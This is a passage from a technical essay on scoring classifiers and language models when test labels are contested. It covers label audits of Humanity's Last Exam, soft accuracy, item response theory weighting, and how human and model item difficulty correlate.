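With the new labels, the program's accuracy on the 161 scans rose from 44.1% to 49.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Label errors therefore explain only a small part of its poor results on those scans.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a language-model test of 2,500 questions written by experts. Its makers selected for difficulty much more aggressively, keeping only questions that leading models had failed. This filter also favours faulty questions, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong if the official answer is wrong. The makers credit more than sixty auditors, but later reviewers reported many errors.

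Zhai and colleagues audited the whole test using outside experts, repeated attempts by language models, and their own reviewers. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the accompanying explanation, which does not affect scores, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers.

The scores give a better idea of how many questions had faults that mattered. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on the text questions where the audit changed the question or the answer, and from 33.4% to 43.3% on all text questions. If its accuracy on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about a quarter of the text questions. The other models' results imply similar shares.

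The seven models in the main comparison kept the same order after these corrections, except that two that had tied were now slightly apart. The wrong labels had lowered all the models' scores by similar amounts, between 8 and 12 points. The audit may exaggerate that effect, because the reviewers used language models' answers to help decide which questions to repair, and the corrected answers could therefore lean towards what models tend to say. Zhai and colleagues also work at Alibaba, whose models were among those tested.

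The faults differed by subject. Among questions that did not pass unchanged, the auditors judged 37% of the answers in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine to be wrong. In engineering and the humanities, they could not decide on roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers. Some of those questions may have no single right answer, while others may only need a specialist the auditors did not have.

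Even one of the questions the audit highlights as mislabelled could instead be ambiguous. It concerns a technique for speeding up a language model, in which a second model drafts text and the main model accepts or rejects each piece. The question asks what share of the drafts would be accepted if one model did both jobs. The official answer was less than 100%, because hardware does the calculations slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which follows from the mathematics of the technique. An expert could reasonably have given either answer, depending on whether they took the question to be about the technique in theory or on a real machine.

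### Leaving contested items out

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman argue that contested items should not be used to compare classifiers at all. In their model, raters always agree on easy items and choose labels at random on hard ones. Some hard items look easy because all the raters happen to choose the same label.

Suppose two people label 1,000 items, use both labels equally often, and disagree on 100. If they guess at random on hard items, they agree on about half of them, so about 100 more hard items are probably hidden among the 900 on which they agree. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate, with 95% confidence, that at most 125 of the agreed items (13.8%) are hard. Two classifiers that are equally good on easy items could then differ by as many as 35 right answers (3.9% of the agreed items) through luck. That limit is cautious. For large samples, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman allow a normal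 approximation, which gives about 16 answers, or 1.8%.

They recommend testing only on the agreed items and publishing an estimate of the remaining noise. Adding raters makes the agreed set cleaner, since five raters guessing between two labels on a hard item would all agree only one time in sixteen. If five raters agree on 660 of 1,000 items, at most 5% of those should be hard, but the test loses about a third of its items.

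If this model is right, difficulty weighting has no justification. No classifier can beat chance on labels that raters chose by flipping coins, and tripling the weight of 20 such items makes 43% of the score depend on chance. Because of those items alone, two equally good classifiers that err independently would typically differ by about 3.2 points on plain accuracy and 6.8 points with triple weighting.

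But of the three causes, the argument covers only ambiguity. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman write about language, where a hard item's correct label "cannot be determined under the current theory". They contrast this with medical conditions, which presumably have a true label even when diagnosis is very difficult. Their argument for leaving out ambiguous sentences therefore does not justify leaving out a scan with a faint bleed.

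A milder policy is to keep contested items but report them separately. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2014), in *Difficult Cases*, did this with a task in which 20 people judged whether words in a text were related in meaning to an earlier word. Items counted as easy if at most two people saw a connection, or at least 17 did. Items with a smaller majority of at least 60% counted as hard, and those with the closest votes went into a third group. A classifier trained on easy items got 78.1% of the easy test items right and 64.3% of the hard ones.

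The 64.3% reflects less skill than it seems to. Another classifier, trained only on hard items, gave every word the same label in 24 of 25 runs and still got 62.6% of the hard test items right, less than two points lower. This supports the view that hard items are of little help in deciding which classifier is better, although these classifiers used only two simple measures of word meaning, and a better classifier might have learned more from them.

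Adding hard items to the training data also lowered accuracy on easy test items, from 78.1% to 76.4%. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009), in *Learning with Annotation Noise*, had shown mathematically that this could happen, and suggested removing hard items from both training and test data.

### Counting clear items more

A tester can give contested items less weight instead of removing them. This fits the thinking behind CrowdTruth, a crowdsourcing method by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty that treats disagreement among raters as a sign of how clear an item is.

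Weighting by clarity reverses difficulty weighting by counting hard items less than easy ones. If each hard item in the 80/20 test counts a third as much as an easy one, wrong labels carry 3.4% of the weight and a perfect classifier scores 96.6%. Wrong labels affect the score less, but hard items now make up less than 8% of it. A's lead over B grows from one point to five, mainly because the test now measures performance mostly on easy items.

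### Scoring against all the answers

Plank and others reject the assumption that every item needs a single reference label. In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) trace disagreement to differences between raters, features of the item, and when the rater answers. Replying to Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, they argue that removing contested items discards information needlessly, because methods exist for scoring classifiers on those items.

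One such method gives a classifier credit equal to the share of raters who chose its answer. On an item that split raters seven to three, the majority label earns 0.7 and the minority label 0.3, so the item's weight is the difference, 0.4. On an evenly split item, both labels earn 0.5 and the weight is zero. Scoring against individual raters thus reduces the weight of contested items without anyone having to choose weights.

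The table compares this with the other proposals for a seven-to-three item. A unanimous item would have a weight of 1 in every row.

| Scoring rule | Credit for majority label | Credit for minority label | Item weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Split items count three times | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Split items left out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight equal to pairwise agreement | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
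| Share of raters who chose the label | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Share who would normally choose it, if f = 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The last row shows the approach of Gordon and colleagues, who remove unstable votes first so that a classifier is not penalised for disagreeing with a rater's slip. They applied it to a well-known test of identifying toxic online comments, on which classifiers reach an AUC of up to 0.95. A classifier that always gave the majority's label would score 1 on the usual test, but it scored only 0.73 against the stable labels of individual raters, and no other classifier could do better. The adjustment made little difference for conventional tasks such as recognising objects in photographs.

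Other methods let the classifier answer with probabilities. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, propose soft accuracy. For each label of an item, take the smaller of two numbers, the share of raters who chose that label and the probability the classifier gave it. Add these up for the item, then average over all items:

soft accuracy = (1/N) · sum of min(Pᵢₖ, Qᵢₖ)

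Here Pᵢₖ is the share of raters who gave item i the label k, Qᵢₖ is the classifier's probability for that label, and N is the number of items. If raters split evenly between two labels and the classifier gives them probabilities of 20% and 80%, it scores 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. An older measure, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, gives the same answer more than 0.9, which Kurniawan and colleagues consider misleadingly close to perfect.

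When an item can have several labels at once, they use soft F1:

soft F1 = 2 · sum of min(Pᵢₖ, Qᵢₖ) / sum of (Pᵢₖ + Qᵢₖ)

Suppose 80% of lawyers say a client's problem involves housing law and 50% say it involves a dispute with neighbours, while a classifier predicts 60% and 70%. The smaller figures for each label, 0.6 and 0.5, add up to 1.1, and all four figures add up to 2.6, so soft F1 is 2 × 1.1 / 2.6, or about 0.85. This version pools all the labels. Another calculates a score for each label and averages the scores, so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

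To test the measures, Kurniawan and colleagues had 18 practising lawyers make about 1,200 comparisons between pairs of classifier outputs for real requests for legal help. Soft F1 with the labels pooled was among the measures that best matched the lawyers' preferences. This is better evidence than most proposals here have, but it comes from a task in which the lawyers' differing interpretations were all considered valid.

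Gordon and colleagues object to soft scores because many classifiers are used to make decisions. A website, for example, must either remove a comment or leave it up. A classifier that exactly predicted a 70/30 split among raters would get a perfect soft score, but at least 30% of the raters would disagree with whichever decision the website made.

The problem is more serious for hard items that have a right answer. If seven doctors in ten overlook a bleed, soft accuracy gives a score of 1 to a classifier that puts the probability of bleeding at 30%, and only 0.3 to one that is certain the patient is bleeding, so it would reward a classifier for making the same mistake as the doctors.

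### When raters would accept more than one label

Most rating tasks force people to pick one label, so even an accurate count of their choices can misrepresent what they think. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking raters to select every label they consider reasonable.

When raters must choose one label, two comments can both be called toxic by 70% of them and harmless by 30%, but for different reasons. For the first comment, every rater might think only their own answer is reasonable, so labelling it toxic contradicts 30% of them. For the second, 40% of raters might accept only "toxic", while the remaining 60% accept both answers and choose between them at random, so labelling it toxic contradicts nobody.

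Guerdan and colleagues model a recorded vote as the result of how raters really interpret the item, lapses of attention, and how people choose when they must pick one of several acceptable labels. Soft accuracy usually scores a classifier against the spread of these forced choices, so it mixes all three influences.

One study compared two ways of choosing a language model to replace human raters, using five commercial models that rated the toxicity of online comments. The model selected by the usual comparison with human labels performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. The figure comes from one dataset, but it shows that the way a question is put to raters can change which classifier appears best.

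### The case for keeping contested items

Dropping contested items raises scores without improving any classifier. Without the 20 hard items, A would score 97.5% and look nearly finished, although it gets 60% of those items wrong. Gordon and colleagues object to this filtering because the discarded cases will still turn up when people use the classifier. Help may also be most valuable in those cases, since a doctor who is unsure about a faint bleed needs a second opinion more than one who can see a large bleed at a glance.

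This is a good reason to keep hard items in the test, but not to give them more weight before their labels are reliable. If a second panel reduced label errors on the 20 hard items from 20% to 5%, a perfect classifier's score with those items weighted triple would rise from 90.3% to 96.7%. Having six experts label each hard item would take 120 extra readings. The 80 easy items would need none, provided that the tester had correctly identified which items were hard.

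Scans can be labelled more accurately because there is a correct answer to find. When a remark is ambiguous, a second panel can only measure more precisely how opinion divides. A tester can report what share of people would accept the classifier's decision, but giving the remark extra weight as a "hard" item would reward classifiers for siding with the majority.

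## Item response theory: estimating difficulty and ability together

Item response theory replaces hand-picked weights with calculated ones. Examiners use it to build and score educational tests such as the SAT. It models how a test-taker's chance of getting an item right depends on their ability and a few properties of the item. If the model is accurate, it also determines how much each item should count towards an estimate of ability. This is a problem for difficulty weighting, because in the two simplest models an item's difficulty has no effect on its weight, and in a model that allows for guessing, harder items should count for less.

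### Three models of an item

Partchev (2004), in *A visual guide to item response theory*, sets out the three standard models. All of them place the test-taker's ability, θ, and the item's difficulty, b, on the same scale. The test-taker can be a person or a classifier. In the one-parameter model, the chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A plot of P against ability is an S-shaped curve. It starts near 0 for test-takers far below the item's difficulty, rises most steeply around that difficulty, and levels off near 1. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. A harder item has the same curve, shifted to the right.

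The two-parameter model adds discrimination, a, which makes the curve steeper or flatter:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If a is 2, the chance of a right answer rises from 12% to 88% as ability goes from one unit below the item's difficulty to one unit above it. If a is 0.5, it rises only from 38% to 62%. Curves with different slopes cross, so one item can be harder than another for weak test-takers and easier for strong ones. Partchev mentions that this upsets some specialists. It is also a problem for difficulty weighting, because which item is harder then depends on who is answering.

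Both models predict that a very weak test-taker will almost never be right, which is wrong if guessing is possible. The three-parameter model therefore adds a floor, g:

P = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With two equally likely labels, a natural choice for g is 0.5. The curve then starts at 50%, and a test-taker whose ability matches the item's difficulty has a 75% chance of answering correctly.

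Usually nobody knows the abilities or the item parameters in advance. *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning* (Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues, 2016) uses a method that starts with rough abilities, such as each classifier's number of right answers. The method estimates the item parameters from those abilities, re-estimates the abilities from the item parameters, and repeats. Dawid and Skene's model alternates similarly between raters' error rates and true labels.

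### Why difficulty drops out

The models assume that, at a given ability, success on one item has no bearing on success on another. The probability of a whole set of answers is then the product of the probabilities of the separate answers, and the ability estimate is the θ that makes this product largest. As before, cᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under the two-parameter model, the logarithm of the product is

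sum of cᵢ·aᵢ(θ − bᵢ) + sum of log(1 − Pᵢ)

At the peak, the slope with respect to θ is zero, which gives

sum of aᵢ·cᵢ = sum of aᵢ·Pᵢ

Only the left side contains the classifier's answers. The right side rises with θ and is the same function for every classifier tested on these items, so a larger sum on the left always means a higher ability estimate. Each item's weight is its discrimination. Difficulty affects the right side, where it helps set the scale, but does not affect which classifier ranks higher.

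If all items discriminate equally, the ability estimates rank classifiers in the same order as plain accuracy does. Classifier A, with 86 right answers, stays ahead of B, with 85. B overtakes A only if the hard items have more than 1.2 times the discrimination of the easy ones. That may be true of a particular test set, but hard items don't necessarily discriminate better, so a tester has to check.

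This seems to contradict the common-sense view that a right answer to a hard item is better evidence of ability. The table shows the chance of a right answer from a strong classifier (θ = 2) and a weak one (θ = 0) on each of two items with a = 1.

| Item | Strong classifier | Weak classifier | A right answer favours | A wrong answer favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (b = 3) | 27% | 5% | the strong one, 5.7 to 1 | the weak one, 1.3 to 1 |
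| Easy (b = −1) | 95% | 73% | the strong one, 1.3 to 1 | the weak one, 5.7 to 1 |

As common sense suggests, a right answer is stronger evidence of ability when the item is hard. But a wrong answer is stronger evidence of weakness when the item is easy. On either item, changing a wrong answer to a right one multiplies the odds in favour of the strong classifier by 7.4. Since an item's weight is the difference in evidence between a right answer and a wrong one, the two items should have the same weight. Mizzaro's rewards and penalties cancelled in the same way.

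The same reasoning applies to the two models in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* that had equal accuracy but different ability estimates. If all items had equal discrimination, the two-parameter model would have given both the same estimate.

### Guessing makes hard items count for less

With a guessing floor, the best weight for an item becomes

weight = a(P − g) / (P(1 − g))

In each of these models, an item's weight is the slope of its curve at the classifier's ability, divided by P(1 − P). For the three-parameter curve, the slope is a(P − g)(1 − P)/(1 − g), so the weight is a(P − g)/[P(1 − g)]. The table shows the weights for a two-label task with a = 1 and g = 0.5.

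| Item's difficulty relative to the classifier's ability | Chance of a right answer | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units below | 99% | 0.99 |
| 2 units below | 94% | 0.94 |
| Equal | 75% | 0.67 |
| 2 units above | 56% | 0.21 |
| 4 units above | 51% | 0.04 |

Lucky guesses make up a larger share of the right answers on hard items. Suppose a classifier either knows the answer or guesses. On an item two units above its ability, it knows the answer 12% of the time and guesses correctly on half of the remaining 88%, so it is right 56% of the time. Only 21% of those right answers come from knowledge, compared with 94% on an item two units below its ability. An item's best weight is its discrimination multiplied by the share of right answers that come from knowledge, so tripling the weight of hard items changes it in the wrong direction.

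Guessing matters much less when there are many labels. With fifty equally likely labels, as in Mayo and colleagues' experiment, g is 0.02 and an item two units above the classifier's ability has a weight of 0.87.

The best weights also depend on the classifier's ability. For a classifier four units more able, the item that was two units too hard is two units too easy, and its weight rises from 0.21 to 0.94. So no single set of weights is best for every classifier on a leaderboard. But if two items have the same a and g, the harder one never gets the larger weight, whatever the classifier's ability.

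The floor, g, is the weakest part of the model. Partchev objects that it is people who guess, not items, and that a test-taker may rule out some answers before guessing among the rest. When Martínez-Plumed and colleagues fitted the model to classifiers on a three-category task, they expected the floors to be related to the categories' frequencies, but four of the items had floors of 0.0002, 0.05, 0.18 and 0.71. They concluded that g mostly gives the curve extra freedom to fit the data. With a = 1, an item whose difficulty is two units above a classifier's ability would get a weight of 0.16 if its floor were 0.71, and 0.29 if its floor were one third.

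### When hard items are worth adding

Hard items can still be valuable in a test. Item information measures how much an item helps to pin down a test-taker's ability. In the two-parameter model it is

information = a²·P(1 − P)

The total information is the sum of the information from each item, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of that total. An item provides the most information when its difficulty equals the test-taker's ability, because the outcome is then least predictable.

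Assuming a = 1, an item of difficulty 0 provides 0.045 units of information about a classifier with an ability of 3, and an item of difficulty 3 provides 0.25. Eighteen of the hard items therefore measure this classifier about as precisely as a hundred of the easy ones. If the classifier gets every item right, its estimated ability is infinite, and measuring its ability requires harder items.

This is a reason to add hard items, but it doesn't justify counting them more. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of 80 easy items and 50% of 20 hard ones right, and all the items have a = 1. Each hard item provides about five times as much information as an easy one. Plain accuracy already uses all the available information, which totals 8.8 units. Counting each hard item three times reduces that to 7.2 units, because the unequal weights make the estimate less precise. Adding 20 more hard items at normal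 weight would raise the total to 13.8.

Guessing changes which items are worth adding. On a two-label task with a = 1, the most informative item is about half a unit easier than the classifier's ability, and it provides 0.09 units of information, compared with a maximum of 0.25 without guessing. An item two units below the classifier's ability provides more than four times as much information as one two units above it. When a tester can't match difficulty to ability exactly, it is better to choose items that are slightly too easy.

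Adaptive tests use this principle to pick items for each test-taker. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies it to language models and notes that discrimination adds most to an item's information when the item's difficulty is close to the model's ability. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted item response models to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. For several of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items were enough to recover the full score, which reduced the number of items needed by 97% to 99%.

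### What exam researchers found

Examiners considered unequal weights long before AI researchers did. Lord (1967), in *An Analysis of the Verbal Scholastic Aptitude Test*, calculated optimum scoring weights for the verbal SAT under the three-parameter model. Wang and Stanley (1970) reviewed the research on giving parts of a test unequal weights, which educational testers call differential weighting. They found that it offered a substantial gain in theory but was rarely worth the effort in practice, especially when the weights applied to whole items.

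The two-parameter model suggests one reason. If a classifier is equally likely to get each item right, the share of the available information that a plain count keeps is

(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)² / (n·(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²))

When half the items have a discrimination of 1 and the other half 2, an unweighted count of correct answers keeps 90% of the information about ability. Perfect weights would recover the other 10%, but a tester can only estimate the discriminations, and errors in those estimates reduce the gain.

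Exam boards try out their items and discard those with flat curves. Most classifier test sets haven't been screened this way, so the best weights could make more difference there than in exams. Much of that difference would come from giving bad items almost no weight.

### Fitting the models to human answers

Lalor and colleagues screened a test set this way in 2016, using people as the test-takers. They took 180 sentence pairs from SNLI. The original five raters had all agreed on the label for half of the pairs, and four of the five had agreed for the rest. About a thousand crowd workers labelled each half, and after attention checks roughly 980 answers per pair remained. Lalor and colleagues fitted a curve to each pair and dropped pairs whose curves were too flat or fitted badly.

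They kept 76 of the 90 pairs with unanimous labels and 48 of the 90 contested ones. Almost all of that gap comes from contested pairs labelled "entailment", meaning the second sentence follows from the first. No model they tried gave a usable description of the answers to those pairs, so they dropped all of them, whereas difficulty weighting would have given them extra weight.

They then scored a neural network on the remaining pairs. An ability of 0 is the average for the crowd workers, and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

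| Label, and original votes for it | Accuracy | Ability | Share of crowd workers below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, 5 of 5 | 96.5% | −0.13 | 45% |
| Contradiction, 5 of 5 | 87.9% | 1.54 | 94% |
| Contradiction, 4 of 5 | 78.9% | 1.78 | 96% |
| Neither, 5 of 5 | 88.0% | 0.42 | 66% |
| Neither, 4 of 5 | 83.0% | 0.44 | 67% |

The network had its highest accuracy, 96.5%, on the entailment pairs, but its ability score was lowest there. People also found those pairs easy, so 96.5% was only about average, while 78.9% on the contested contradictions was better than nearly everyone's result. The accuracy and ability columns aren't strictly comparable, because accuracy covers a larger set of pairs.

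All the pairs that survived fitted the two-parameter model, with no significant guessing, so each pair's weight within a row was its discrimination. This therefore doesn't support weighting by difficulty. Difficulty placed the network's result on a human scale, as it would make marks from an easy exam comparable with marks from a hard one. That scale is based on human responses, and different items may be hard for a classifier.

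### Fitting the models to classifiers

Most later work uses classifiers or language models as the test-takers. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues ran 128 classifiers from 15 families on an artificial set of 200 points, of which they had deliberately mislabelled 10%. The item response model gave negative discrimination to exactly the 20 mislabelled points, meaning that weaker classifiers matched the reference label on those points more often than stronger ones did.

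Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also included an imaginary classifier that always gave the reference label. Its accuracy was 100%, but many other classifiers received higher ability estimates because it had also matched the 20 wrong labels, and matching a label that good classifiers reject lowers the estimate. Once the researchers removed those 20 items, the imaginary classifier ranked first.

Item response theory can expose a classifier that has copied the raters' mistakes, which accuracy cannot do. Weighting by inverse solve rate would tend to raise that classifier's score. But item response theory can expose it only if most good classifiers disagree with the wrong label. If they all learned the same mistake from the same raters, the item will look normal. An unusual item with a correct label can also have negative discrimination, so it is better to check items with negative discrimination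 than to delete them automatically.

A simulation in *Item Response Theory for NLP*, a tutorial by Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), shows that the hardest items may contribute little. It has ten test-takers and 1,000 items: 800 easy, 150 moderate and 50 hard. Some items, including about one in five of the hard ones, are invalid, and answers to invalid items are coin flips. The fitted abilities and plain accuracy on all 1,000 items both rank the test-takers correctly. Accuracy on the hard items alone puts eight of the 45 pairs in the wrong order and ties four more.

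The same simulation gives a reason to be cautious about fitted weights. The fitted model gave higher discrimination estimates for the valid hard items than for the others, although the formula that generated the answers gave all valid items the same discrimination. Ten test-takers are too few to estimate each item's discrimination reliably. Adding more models as test-takers doesn't always solve the problem, because the theory assumes that test-takers answer independently, and fifty variants of one language model share many of their mistakes. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, also say that the usual fitting methods are slow and numerically unstable on large benchmarks, and propose a faster one.

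### More than one ability

All three models assume that a single number describes each test-taker's ability. If discriminations are positive, a classifier with higher ability must have a better chance of getting each item right. Classifier A did better than B on the easy items and worse on the hard ones. Each gap is small enough to be due to chance, but if both are real, a single ability number for each classifier can't account for the results, and any score that ranks one above the other leaves out that the lower-ranked one is better on some items.

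Real tests often measure several abilities. Lalor and colleagues needed a separate ability estimate for each of their three labels. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three factors explained most of the differences between models on safety benchmarks: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) uses a model that also allows a test-taker to do unexpectedly well or badly on particular items. These refinements describe the data better, but anyone who wants one overall score must again decide how much each ability should count.

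Even a perfect estimate of ability doesn't account for how much it matters to get each case right. If strong and weak classifiers were equally likely to miss advanced diabetic retinopathy, photographs of it would have a discrimination of zero and no weight in the estimate, however harmful each miss was.

### Plotting accuracy against difficulty

A tester can avoid weights by reporting accuracy for each difficulty group, as Mayo and colleagues did. Plotting the results from the easiest group to the hardest gives a curve for each classifier. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues drew such curves for a set of 270 heart patients, which they split into six groups after removing the items with negative discriminations.

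One method, which labels each patient like the two most similar patients in the data, was the best of the nine at low and medium difficulty but the second worst on the hardest group. Its overall accuracy of 93% does not show this weakness. A random forest was the most accurate on the hardest group at 83%, followed by a neural network at 81% and a support vector machine at 78%. Each group had at most 45 patients, so the standard error of each figure is about six points and the order of those three could easily be due to chance.

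The curve also lets users apply their own mix of cases, as in the earlier comparison of A and B. *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) recommends such curves over averages for tests to which developers have added hard items. In its example, an image classifier has 77% accuracy on the original mix of CIFAR-10 pictures and 69% on a harder mix. Unlike the two averages, the curves show how much of the drop comes from the mix and how much from a change in performance at a given difficulty level. Anyone who knows the original share of pictures at each level can also use the curves to recover accuracy on the original mix.

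Reweighting results by difficulty works only if the hard items in the test resemble those in the original data. Jeong and colleagues used a set of brain scans enriched with radiologists' mistakes, so its hard items did not resemble the original ones, and reweighting would still have made the radiologists look worse than they were.

A tester also needs to know the difficulty of each new item before placing it on the curve. Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *When AI Difficulty is Easy*, trained programs to predict difficulty from an item's features, so that testers don't have to run a panel of models on every new case. The predictions were good for most of their 18 benchmarks, including handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, but poor for CIFAR-10 and two collections of film reviews.

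## Whether items hard for people are hard for classifiers

Researchers who have compared human and classifier difficulty item by item have usually found a moderate link. In recent work, it is often too weak for a tester to predict from raters' behaviour which items a particular model will get wrong. Premise 2 of the argument for difficulty weighting relies on something like the assumption that people and classifiers struggle with the same items, since it treats human difficulty as the difficulty of the item itself.

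### Comparing error rates item by item

For each item, a researcher calculates the share of people and the share of models, or of repeated runs of one model, that got it wrong. They then rank the items by each share and compare the two rankings, usually with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

Noise in either error rate pulls the correlation towards zero. If three people label a picture, one slip moves its error rate from 0 to 33%, and the slip has nothing to do with what models find hard. For an ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the effect is roughly

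observed correlation = true correlation × √(Rₕ·Rₘ)

Here Rₕ and Rₘ are the reliabilities of the human and model error rates, meaning the share of the variation between items that reflects real differences in difficulty rather than chance. Rank correlations shrink in a similar way.

Suppose people and models find exactly the same items hard, so the true correlation between their error rates is 1. Suppose also that both have an average error rate of 20%, and that the true rates vary between items with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The table shows the correlation a researcher should expect to observe.

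| Raters per item | 1 model | 8 models | 50 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

A correlation of 0.35 is therefore compatible with a perfect match between human and classifier difficulty if it comes from three raters and one model, but it would show a weak link if it came from fifty raters and fifty models.

Researchers estimate how noisy the human error rates are by splitting the raters at random into two halves and correlating the halves' error rates across items. If the correlation is r, the reliability of the whole panel is 2r/(1 + r). A correlation of 0.6 gives a reliability of 0.75, and the highest correlation any model could be expected to reach with that panel is √0.75, or about 0.87.

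### Evidence of a link, 2017 to 2023

Early studies mostly found that models did worse where people did worse. In *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty*, Lalor, Wu and colleagues (2017) tested three neural networks on the 180 sentence pairs from the 2016 crowd study and on 134 film-review sentences labelled by a thousand people. They estimated each item's difficulty by fitting item response models to people's answers. All three networks were more likely to be right on items people found easier. Extra training data also helped more on easy items than on hard ones.

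On the film reviews, two of the networks got worse at the hardest sentences as their training data grew. Lalor and colleagues suspect that those sentences are more subjective. One hard sentence, "Still, it gets the job done - a sleepy afternoon rental", has the official label "negative".

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) collected 100 human labels for each of 4,645 items about how sentences relate to each other. The best models of the time were almost perfect on items where people agreed strongly, but barely better than guessing on items where people agreed least.

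*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) also found that thirteen classifiers and the human raters all did worse on small photographs that took people longer to label or that split their votes. Mayo and colleagues' 2023 results with short viewing times also suggest that images hard for people tend to be hard for classifiers.

But the link nearly disappeared when the researchers sorted the pictures by how hard they were for classifiers. Human accuracy then rose with a slope of only 0.11 or 0.08, depending on the measure, compared with 1.00 for the classifiers. Both results can be true if, for example, 5% of the pictures are hard for everyone and another 15% are hard only for classifiers. Classifiers would then do badly on every picture that people find hard, but only a quarter of the pictures that are hard for classifiers would also be hard for people.

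### How contested labels lower everyone's accuracy

Models can also do badly on contested items because the reference labels are hard to predict. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, had five people judge whether each of 10,753 tweets was offensive, then scored a classifier separately on tweets with votes of 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2. They did the same for 81 entries to OffensEval 2020, a competition in detecting offensive language, using new votes on a sample of its test tweets. They measured F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses offensive tweets or flags harmless ones.

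The second and third columns below are a separate calculation. They assume that every possible division of opinion in the population is equally common.

| Vote | Chance that a sixth rater gives the majority label | Chance that most people would give it | F1 of the classifier | Average F1 of the competition entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 86% | 98% | 0.860 | 0.915 |
| 4–1 | 71% | 89% | 0.768 | 0.817 |
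| 3–2 | 57% | 66% | 0.574 | 0.656 |

The assumption is reasonable for these tweets. It predicts that a third of them fall at each level, and the actual shares were 43%, 29% and 28%. The classifier's score fell about as much as a sixth human rater's would have, though the columns are only roughly comparable because F1 and accuracy are different measures. Even a classifier that always gave the answer most people would give would match a 3–2 label only 66% of the time. Much of the apparent link between what is hard for people and what is hard for models on such tasks may therefore come from unpredictable labels.

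The labels on split tweets still carry some information. A classifier trained only on tweets on which raters split 3–2 reached an F1 of 0.639, which fell to 0.505 when Leonardelli and colleagues replaced the training labels with random ones. This counts against Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's assumption that raters choose at random on hard items. Agreement among five classifiers trained in slightly different ways correlated with agreement among the raters at 0.51, which is some evidence, without relying on reference labels, that items hard for people are also hard for classifiers.

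### Recent comparisons where the answer is a fact

Tasks with a factual answer avoid most of this problem. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used 1,200 simulated videos in which objects roll, fall or collide. People and models saw the first part of each video and predicted whether two of the objects would touch. The best model, V-JEPA2, was right 73.2% of the time and people 74.2%, but how hard a video was for people correlated at only 0.38 with how hard it was for the model. About 100 people judged each video, so noise in the human figures explains little of why the correlation is low.

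On videos that fewer than half of the people got right, people scored 30.7% and V-JEPA2 scored 50.4%. People were bound to score low because the videos were chosen by their mistakes, but 30.7% is well below the 50% that guessing would give, so these videos mislead people. The model performed at about chance, and Li and colleagues do not credit it with better physical reasoning. Difficulty weighting would give these videos extra weight and so reward a model for guessing.

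The link is somewhat stronger in competition mathematics. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) took 500 problems from each of two collections and compared difficulty labels derived from people with the share of eight language models that failed each problem. The correlations were 0.354 and 0.535, which they describe as moderate agreement. Eight models give only a rough failure rate for each problem, and this noise lowers the correlations. If the rates are as noisy as in the invented example above, the true correlations are about 0.42 and 0.63.

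*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 on six tests, including vocabulary, mathematics and mental rotation. The tests that were hard for children tended to be hard for models too, especially the larger models, but even the best models matched the children less closely than two random halves of the children matched each other. Within each test, the correlations between how hard items were for children and for models were mostly positive but small. Children did relatively better at addition, and models at fractions. In mental rotation, children did better with flat shapes and models with solid ones.

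*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence of a link between what is hard for people and what is hard for models. People and 26 models used text, audio or video of 20-second conversations to judge whether the speakers already knew each other. Human and model accuracy across the 96 conversations correlated at 0.20 for text, 0.56 for audio and 0.34 for video.

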